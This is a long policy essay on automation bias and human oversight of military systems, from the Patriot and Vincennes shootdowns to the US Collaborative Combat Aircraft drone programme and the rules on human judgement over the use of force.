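Army instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that Patriot also now has a setting called Weapon Safe, which makes it wait for explicit consent before firing, without anyone having to put the launchers on standby. By Hawley's reasoning, however, consent adds little if the crew cannot judge the target. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent. The crews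 in that test had not met their training goals, so it did not show whether good training would have been enough. Hawley has become doubtful that any training can make people reliable at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

### Ding's argument about how the Army bought the software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks explanations that focus on the crews miss earlier causes. The Defense Department usually buys software by the "waterfall" method, in which specification, design, construction and testing happen in a fixed order. Operators give their opinions near the end, when changes are expensive. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, used this method after winning a contract in 1985 to modernise the software. Operators and pilots learned that Patriot had trouble telling friends from enemies, but the Army left the crews to cope with the problem.

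Ding gives two reasons to doubt that better crews would have prevented the shootdowns. First, even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to decide whether to overrule the system. Second, training does not fix the fault, whereas advice from operators earlier on might have led to classification rules that the Army could adapt to each enemy.

The Tornado case supports the argument about classification rules, since rules written for Iraq's weapons might not have matched a descending Tornado. But it counts against the claim about time, because if waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, a crew trained on false alarms could have saved it with the existing software.

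The F/A-18 case is less clear-cut. Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee the false tracks. But units put their launchers on standby because Patriot had no convenient way to stay alert while withholding fire. Earlier advice from operators might have led developers to add something like Weapon Safe before the war. The tactical director would then have had to give separate consent, but might well have given it because everyone was by then so confident that the track was a missile.

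A weakness of Ding's theory is that the waterfall method was normal and must also have produced many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft, so it cannot by itself explain why Patriot did. Ding contrasts Patriot with software that the US Air Force developed with constant advice from its users and used to schedule flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That software worked well, but in a single operation and at a very different task.

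The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley also blames the acquisition process. The number of wrongful launches is the number of false alarms multiplied by the share that the crew fails to catch. Developers mostly determine the number of false alarms, and training and culture affect the share. If a crew catches none, halving the false alarms or teaching the crew to catch half of them would each halve the wrongful launches. Reducing false alarms may also make crews worse at catching them, because a crew that rarely sees a false alarm gets little practice at recognising one.

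Over-trust therefore remains a good explanation for the shootdowns, but it came mainly from the Army, which had taught the crews to trust Patriot about as much as they did. The Army kept teaching crews to trust the system even though its testers had evidence that it misclassified aircraft.

### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated Aegis air defence system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. In this case the crew would have done better to rely on the Aegis data.

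The usual reading is that the crew rejected the information from Aegis. Investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it. Ding describes later research that puts more weight on the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare successive figures in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing the direction of change. By Ding's count, the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

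According to another reconstruction in Ding's article, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

If that is what happened, the Vincennes crew's mistake was to believe the system, and the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. It does show that correct data in a computer cannot prevent an error if the display makes them hard to use. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have made the data easier to use, and a Patriot crew told to trust their system less would still have had no better way to check it.

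### The shootdowns of 2024 and 2026

More recent shootdowns resemble the Patriot cases, but official findings do not yet support treating them as over-trust in automation.

In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile hit, and both crew members ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), published in both Marine Corps Times and Air Force Times, reports that the ship had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile. According to the article, the Navy's 152-page investigation found the shootdown avoidable and described the captain as having "low situational awareness". The article also mentions rushed training and failed equipment.

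The Navy's summary, as described in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, lists three problems, none of which concerns trust in automation. The cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the strike group, the group had too little cohesion, and the cruiser's crew failed to challenge one another forcefully. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group.

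Even less is known about the friendly fire that brought down three American F-15s in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported four days later that both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but had not explained it. Most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Despite its title, the article gives no evidence that AI was involved. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the event only as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

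An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and does not mention automation (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is still under way.

### How far the lessons apply to UCAVs

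The same false-alarm calculation applies to a UCAV searching roads for missile launchers, because it will pass far more lorries than launchers. Commanders need an estimate of how common real targets are before they can tell a pilot how far to trust the label.

The case for firing quickly is weaker for a UCAV than it was for the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was about to hit them and could not move their battery out of its way. A UCAV can often fly another orbit for a better look. It has nobody aboard, so its commander can accept losing it more readily than losing a Patriot crew. The difference is smaller when the UCAV is protecting a crewed fighter from an incoming missile, which is close to Patriot's task.

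In other respects, a pilot with four UCAVs is worse off than Patriot's operators, who had one system to supervise and no aircraft to fly. Investigators could also read Patriot's classification rules afterwards and see that they were too broad. A UCAV's image classifier may have learned from examples, in which case it would contain no such rules.

The loss of the F/A-18 is the most direct warning about adjustable autonomy, because the tactical director's order was fatal in the system's current mode but would have been safe in another. Four UCAVs with two possible levels of autonomy each have 16 combinations, and a pilot who changes the levels during a mission has to remember the current one. An order such as "move into attack position" should therefore mean the same thing at every level, and consent to fire should always require a separate action.

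## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

The US Air Force will soon have to settle what each order to a UCAV means, because it has started buying them for fighter pilots to command from the cockpit. Two designs of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are in production in December 2026, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. (Test aircraft have an extra Y in their names, for prototype, as in YFQ-44A.)

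The U.S. Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Trevithick (2026) reports a goal of at least 500 by 2032 in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Going from 150 in 2030 to 500 in 2032 would take about 175 new aircraft a year.

The price of a CCA is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official in charge of fighter purchases, puts it at no more than roughly a third of an F-35's, or under about $30 million (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for buying CCAs (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*). That would pay for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each,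 though the budget documents don't specify a quantity.

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that carries out the pilot's orders. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It ordered the aircraft about a year before it will know which company's software its pilots have to trust. F-22 pilots will be the first to command CCAs from the air, and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 should follow.

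### What the F-22 pilot ordered

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The pilot sent the CCA "high-level tactical directives", and its software flew the manoeuvres needed to carry them out (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The combat tasks were simulated.

The published descriptions do not list the directives, but a test earlier in the year suggests what they may have been. In that test, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone. According to Army Recognition, the orders covered waypoints, a combat air patrol (guarding an area of airspace) and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the pilot gave them on a tablet.

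These orders differ greatly in how much they leave the software to decide. A pilot who sends a waypoint has chosen where the drone goes, while one who orders a patrol lets the drone choose its own turns and perhaps where to point its sensors.

The October test showed that a pilot's orders could reach a CCA and that its software could follow them. CCAs had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but those fighters did not control them. Because the test used only one CCA, it could not show how well a pilot supervises several, and following orders did not show that the software could identify a target. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software had, for the first time, flown in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

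### Who decides what

The clearest public example of an attack is a missile test in July 2026. According to an Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the YFQ-44A took off, Anduril's software received a target track (a target's position and movement), an operator ordered the aircraft to attack, and it fired.

The table combines this account with those of the other tests.

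| Decision | What a person does | What the software does | What remains unclear in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Gives waypoints or broader orders | Flies the manoeuvres | How far it may depart from an order |
| Formation | Not stated | Keeps CCAs in formation | Who may change or break the formation |
| Sensing | Not stated | Takes in target tracks | Who decides where the sensors look |
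| Choice of target | Orders an attack on a track | Combines sensor data first | Whether it also labels and ranks targets |
| Weapon release | Makes the decision | Runs the firing sequence | How broad one approval can be |
| Lost data link | Not stated | Not stated | Whether the CCA goes home, carries on or finishes an attack |

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

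The pilot's control over an attack depends heavily on those parameters. If the pilot approves an immediate attack on one track, that is level 5 on the scale of autonomy, management by consent. If the pilot could approve attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for the next ten minutes, the software would choose the targets, although a human would still have decided to allow weapons.

Suppose the software mistakes 1 in 100 friendly aircraft for hostile ones, and 20 friendly aircraft cross the area in those ten minutes. The chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A pilot asked to approve each attack separately could catch the mistake. Nothing published suggests that the Air Force intends the broader kind of approval, but the Air Force's wording does not rule it out.

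Even with narrow approvals, the software influences the choice of target. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, expects a system that gathers data from a huge number of sensors, tries to interpret it, and passes the result to the person who decides what to shoot. That person can approve or refuse what the system presents, but may never hear about a vehicle or aircraft that the system filtered out.

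The July test provides little evidence of how well this works. The missile was inert and the target digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), so there was no real aircraft to misidentify.

An Australian test went further by using a real target. On 8 December 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat working with a crewed radar aircraft and an F/A-18F fighter destroyed a jet-powered target drone with the same type of missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025). Because the target was a drone on a test range, the shot could not show how the team would tell friend from enemy in a crowded sky.

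Boeing's announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025), called this an "autonomous weapon engagement". The US Air Force says its own CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. But White also uses "autonomously" for what a CCA does after the pilot's decision, so the word doesn't reliably show who decides, and the difference may be more in vocabulary than in practice.

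### When the link fails

An enemy will try to jam the link between the fighter and its CCAs. The Air Force states that a human operator keeps command and control of a CCA "at all times", but this cannot be literally true when the aircraft is out of contact. TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* quotes an interview in which Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng said that the company's software can carry out a mission with no remote pilot, communications or GPS.

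Both statements could be true if "command" includes orders given before the link failed. The difficult case is an attack the pilot has already approved. Suppose the pilot approves a shot, the link fails, and ten seconds later the pilot learns the target is friendly. If the CCA carries on, the pilot has no way to withdraw approval.

The CCA could instead hold its fire whenever it loses contact. That would protect friendly aircraft from its weapons, but an enemy could then disarm the CCAs by jamming the link, and a crewed fighter counting on them could be shot down. As a compromise, approval to fire could expire after a few seconds or on any change in the track's identification. Whichever rule the Air Force chooses, its pilots need to know it before they decide how much to delegate. The Air Force does not appear to have published such a rule.

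### Three drones or eight

The number of CCAs per pilot is also unsettled. Trevithick notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter. By the fan-out formula, a pilot who needs 20 seconds to deal with each CCA can manage three if each can go unattended for 40 seconds. To manage eight, the pilot must be able to leave each one unattended for 140 seconds, or longer once waiting time is counted.

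On 1 December 2026, Cropsey told a conference on military simulation and training that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Before turning to CCAs, he spoke about the wider military problem and said the mental load was already overwhelming operators.

More CCAs also mean less checking of each one. Suppose each CCA makes one proposal a minute, such as a target label or a change of route, and 5% of proposals are wrong. The pilot can spare 20 seconds a minute from flying the fighter to check proposals. Checking one properly takes ten seconds and catches an error 90% of the time. The pilot can therefore make 40 checks in a 20-minute mission, however many CCAs there are.

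| CCAs | Proposals | Share the pilot can check | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 67% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 50% | 4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 160 | 25% | 8 | 6.2 |

The pilot catches an average of 1.8 errors in every row because the number of checks is the same. Going from three CCAs to eight multiplies the proposals by less than three but the uncaught errors by about five. To bring the uncaught errors back down to 1.2 with eight CCAs, the developers would have to cut the error rate from 5% to about 1%. The pilot would then find an error in fewer than half of all missions and get little practice at catching them.

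A sensible pilot would check proposals about weapons first, rather than choosing at random. If one in ten proposals concerns a weapon, eight CCAs produce 16 of these in 20 minutes, and the pilot has time to check them all. That is a good argument for keeping weapons approval with the pilot and letting most other proposals through. This works less well if the requests arrive together. If all eight CCAs request permission to fire in the same half minute, the pilot has less than four seconds for each, even with nothing else to do.

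Cropsey proposes keeping the decisions simple. He compares the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use, and wants the choice to be "largely intuitive" for a person in the middle of a battle. This would help with workload. But a phone's owner sees at once if it has opened the wrong application, while a pilot who approves a shot based on a wrong label may not notice the mistake until the missile reaches its target. The simplest display would also leave out the evidence against the label.

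The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of CCAs to one another. This could relieve an overloaded pilot, but the pilot who takes over has not seen the CCA's earlier mistakes and may not know what the previous pilot authorised it to do. The handover would have to include this information.

### The April crash and changing software

In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off. General Atomics' test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the decision to award production contracts to both companies.

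Trust should be specific to a task, so the crash is a reason to doubt the aircraft's flight software at take-off, but not its ability to identify a target.

Published accounts of the other tests mostly report milestones and give few details of failed attempts or software errors. This is normal for a military programme, but outsiders cannot estimate reliability without knowing, for example, whether a successful missile shot was the first attempt or the tenth.

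The software fix also raises a more general problem, because software can change faster than pilots adjust their trust in it. The Air Force wants mission software that it can update quickly and move between aircraft, and it can buy licences from any of six companies over six years. A pilot may spend a year learning that one version identifies radars well and decoys badly. After an update or a change of supplier, some of that knowledge will be wrong, although the aircraft will look the same.

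Updates may well improve reliability, and pilots who kept their old habits would then trust the aircraft too little. Pilots need to know which tasks an update affects and how the new version performed in testing. Tseng presents shared improvement as an advantage, since every aircraft always has the best available AI pilot. But every aircraft would also share that pilot's faults, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they are right.

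### How the services plan to build trust

Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who made CCAs a priority, argued in July 2026 that operators would come to trust the aircraft through simulation, exercises and experience in the field. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is a reasonable account of how trust should be calibrated, since it ties trust to evidence.

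In spring 2026, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the exercise was meant to let operators shape tactics earlier than usual. Cropsey wants the services to make their mistakes in simulation before risking people in flight.

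The simulated CCA has to be as fallible as the real one, though. If it identifies 98% of targets correctly and the real one 85%, a pilot whose trust matches the simulated aircraft's accuracy will over-trust the real one by 13 percentage points. Developers can easily make this mistake, because the simulator's data include every target's true identity and the simulated CCA will misidentify targets only if they program it to.

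The Navy puts more weight on real flying. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a fighter tactics instructor, told TWZ in 2025 that simulation will have a place but that "there has to be some element of live flight" (*Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*). Jbeily said a pilot's wings are a sign of trust because they show that the pilot has completed standard training and will behave predictably. Jbeily wants drones to be equally predictable and wants to be able to ask after a flight why a drone did what it did.

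The debriefs are probably the most useful part of this. Suppose a CCA mistakes a nearby decoy for a radar and the radar for a decoy, then mixes up the two and attacks the radar. The attack would look like a success, and only an account of the CCA's reasoning would show the pilot that it was luck.

Live flights give pilots good evidence about behaviour they can see, such as whether a CCA keeps its distance. In the simulator experiment with lagging CCAs, the pilots could see which aircraft was at fault. But Jbeily points out that in operations the drones may be dozens or even hundreds of miles away. A pilot at that distance would depend on the CCA's own reports.

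In 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon, who directed the Marine Corps' aviation planning group, raised a more basic concern. He said the Marines still had much to learn about flying a drone next to an F-35 without the two "hitting each other". TWZ noted that the AI-controlled X-62A and the F-16 it faced in a mock dogfight exchanged data throughout. A drone would not receive such data from an enemy aircraft, or from a friendly one with a broken radio.

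Marines who keep their distance from such a drone are responding correctly, not showing algorithm aversion, because no one has yet shown that it can avoid them. The Corps has since chosen the XQ-58 Valkyrie for its own programme. An officer told Breaking Defense (2026) that testing over the next couple of years would establish whether the new version, which has landing gear, is safe and effective to fly.

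### Do the plans test for over-trust?

Most public discussion of trust in CCAs treats too little trust as the problem. In a 2022 Mitchell Institute report, the former F-16 pilot Heather Penney warned that pilots might not fully trust their drones if the Air Force did not design for teamwork from the start (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, describes the task as getting leaders and operators "comfortable" with AI agents.

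A pilot who is reluctant to send a reliable CCA ahead and instead flies into range of a missile battery takes a risk that the Air Force bought the CCA to avoid. But pilots can also grow more comfortable with a CCA that hasn't become more reliable, and none of the plans described here includes a test that a pilot could fail by trusting a CCA too much.

Parts of these efforts could still reveal over-trust. Penney wanted pilots not only to trust a drone but to understand how it should perform and to keep control of it in a chaotic battle. Jbeily's debriefs could uncover mistakes that a pilot missed. Avi-Go's *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals* reports that a CCA test pilot wants manuals for people who supervise autonomous agents. Manuals that listed the conditions in which the software performs badly would give pilots a reason to trust it less in those conditions. Researchers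 have also planted faults and bad advice in experiments with simulated CCAs, so methods for studying over-trust already exist.

The Air Force's software contracts could discourage or encourage over-trust. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback. This gives suppliers a strong reason to listen to pilots, which Patriot's developers lacked. However, pilots may rate software lower if it keeps warning them that its outputs are uncertain. The Air Force also considers combat performance, and it could add a measure of how often pilots accept the software's errors.

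Such a measure would need many trials. If pilots reject 29 consecutive wrong proposals to fire, the Air Force can be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten such errors, provided the trials are independent. The errors should also be about as rare as in real missions, because a pilot who meets one every few minutes has reason to be on guard.

If the pilot in the earlier example has three CCAs, one proposal in ten concerns weapons, and 5% of those are wrong, the pilot would see a wrong weapons proposal about once every three missions. Seeing 29 of them would take about 97 missions, or 32 hours. Sixteen pilots could cover those hours in a simulator in two hours each, but the result would describe the group as a whole, and one pilot who approved everything could go unnoticed.

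## Rules requiring human judgment over the use of force

No published US rule specifies how many wrong proposals a pilot must catch before commanding armed drones. The main policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called the word flexible and said no single level of judgement suits every situation.

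### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them, so it does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon that fires unless its operator stops it (level 6 on the scale of autonomy) counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft.

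| Order from the pilot | Category | Does a weapon meant for such orders need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Strike this vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot down that flight of four enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Strike any missile launcher on this road in the next ten minutes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the UCAVs unless I stop you | Autonomous, with supervision | No, because it defends deployed drones |

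The second row shows that one decision can cover several shots even with a semi-autonomous weapon. Its software may also find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. Under the directive, these functions do not make the weapon autonomous as long as the operator selects the target, but a pilot can easily over-trust a UCAV that performs them. A UCAV that mislabels a fuel lorry as a launcher and proposes a strike is semi-autonomous whether the pilot studies the picture for a minute or approves the strike in two seconds.

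Weapons that need senior review must be approved by three top officials before formal development and by three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Patriot's automatic mode, which contributed to the shootdowns of 2003, would probably be exempt as a supervised defensive system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

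Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that tests have shown that the interface and training let people exercise appropriate judgement. Weapons that fire only with the pilot's approval do not go through this check, although that approval may be their main protection against a mislabelled target.

The directive still requires realistic tests of both categories against adversaries who adapt, and further tests after software changes. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, and must periodically review whether operators understand its limitations. The directive never uses the term "automation bias", but its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". It also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

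Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon outside its category, but the only technical change needed might be to a setting.

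The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it does not cover early research either. Collaborative Combat Aircraft were in early research then and are now in production. The Air Force's statements about human control of weapon release suggest that it intends them only for semi-autonomous use. If so, they will not need the senior review.

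### The revision ordered in 2026

The phrase about human judgement has not changed since the first version in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that a change would have been very significant, because the phrase is central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

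CSIS, another think tank, wants the update to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for a team of UCAVs, where the planning software that assigns targets may not be aboard any of the aircraft that fire. But the proposed definition covers only software that can act without further human intervention, so it would exclude a planner that gives a hurried pilot a bad list of targets to approve.

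A Senate committee has proposed going further than the directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, which could help commanders better estimate how far to trust each system. The House committee's version is less specific, and neither was law when Liang wrote. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text does not define the required judgment.

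A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, though the official may be right about how the military has used its weapons so far.

### Automation bias in two international texts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It says that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they can make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

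The other text comes from the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, says that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but does not name any measures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously.

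The draft applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A UCAV that waits for the pilot's approval therefore seems to fall outside it, even though errors of commission are most likely with that kind of weapon. The clause on automation bias would still help with the veto arrangement, where a supervisor may fail to stop a strike, and with a commander's decision to send out an autonomous weapon. The Political Declaration has less legal force, but it covers the use of military AI more broadly, including a pilot's approval of a UCAV's proposal.

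The talks had produced no treaty by December 2026. At a conference that ended on 21 November, the convention's 128 member states, which decide by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

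### What a useful approval needs

A pilot who must approve a strike can stop a wrongful one only if they have enough information and time, can recognise the error and are free to refuse. Requiring human approval may therefore not prevent over-trust, although many people expect it to because the person approving can also refuse.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that as militaries automated these systems over several decades, operators came to play a minimal part in specific decisions to fire, and that militaries came to accept this as normal without openly debating it. In their view, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's choice.

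Operators often rely on information from the machine they are supposed to check. A pilot may have a clear picture of a building but no independent evidence of what it is used for. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date (NOTUS). The article does not establish that AI chose the target. But someone who compared the aerial picture with the records might have found that the building and location matched, and approved the strike.

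Time is short partly because automation speeds up operations. NOTUS also repeats a report that the AI model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, or one every 86 seconds. Many people would have been working at once, so each could have had longer than that for a decision, but each decision needs more than a glance. If a UCAV holds its fire until the pilot answers, lack of time causes wrongful strikes only when pilots answer without checking, because other requests are waiting or because they think the target will escape.

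People recognise errors more easily when they can see the evidence. In the West Point study, cadets who could check an aircraft's picture against a guide followed only about 8% of the AI's wrong advice. A pilot who sees only a label and a confidence score cannot make a similar check. Bode and Watts require operators to understand the system's weaknesses, which is also harder when the system is a classifier that learned from examples, because its developers may not know in advance which vehicles it will confuse.

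Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to judge from the rules, because a pilot may have the authority to refuse and still be reluctant to use it. Suppose a UCAV makes 200 proposals to strike launchers, but ten of the targets are really lorries. A careful pilot refuses 20 proposals, including eight of the wrong ones. The pilot has prevented eight wrongful strikes and let 12 real launchers go. Some of those launchers will later fire, and the commander will hear about them. Nothing will happen to the eight lorries, so nobody may ever learn that the pilot was right about them. From what the commander sees, the pilot seems to show algorithm aversion, which gives the next pilot a reason to approve more proposals.

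In civilian government, similar pressures lead human supervisors to approve decisions routinely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking they require. Green adds that the policies can do harm, because a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable.

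Warning people about automation bias may not be enough either. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, find that the act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In a cockpit, the context would include the number of drones and how the squadron treats a pilot who refuses.

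An invented example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a UCAV proposes a wrongful strike. There is an 80% chance that the pilot has the necessary information, a 70% chance of enough time given the information, a 75% chance of then recognising the error, and a 90% chance of refusing after recognising it. The chance that the pilot stops the strike is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.38.

Each condition for stopping a wrongful strike is more likely than not to hold, but human approval still stops only 38% of these strikes. Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase that share to only 45%, while giving the pilot enough time in every case would increase it to 54%. Human approval is well worth having, but it stops far fewer wrongful strikes than most people would assume from the phrase "a human is always in the loop".

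### Training, limits and the alternative

Defenders of human approval reply that training can reduce bias. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often, which gives this some support, although training may not have been the cause. Training is more likely to work if it includes wrong advice, so that pilots practise refusing it, and if the squadron then tests them. Green similarly proposes requiring civilian agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

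A stronger reply is that people can exercise judgement before the mission, when they have more time. Commanders can limit where, for how long and how many times a UCAV may attack, and which kinds of target it may strike. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles, the UCAV strikes 46 of the 50 launchers and 16 of the 50 harmless vehicles. Suppose the commander confines it to a road closed to civilian traffic, with 40 of the launchers but only ten of the harmless vehicles. If its error rates stay the same, it strikes about three harmless vehicles instead of 16, even if nobody catches any mistakes. Adding an approval step that stops 38% of wrongful strikes lowers this to two. The same approval step without the limit would leave ten.

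The limit puts ten launchers out of reach, and the UCAV misses about three of the others. Even so, if a wrongful strike counts as ten times as bad as a miss, the weighted total of errors is about 45, compared with 164 without the limit. A cap on the number of attacks would contain the damage if every UCAV in the team had the same fault, though it would not make any label more accurate.

Limits depend on someone's knowledge of the area, which may be incomplete; for example, refugees may use a closed road. Limits also suit fixed targets and quiet areas better than a moving battle over a town. The directive partly addresses these problems by requiring a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area.

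The last reply is that errors would still happen without the machine. In October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander there, said that during the mission the aircraft's targeting system had correctly lined up with the intended building. If the crew had trusted the system more, they might not have attacked the hospital, but they disregarded it because the hospital seemed to match the description they had heard over the radio.

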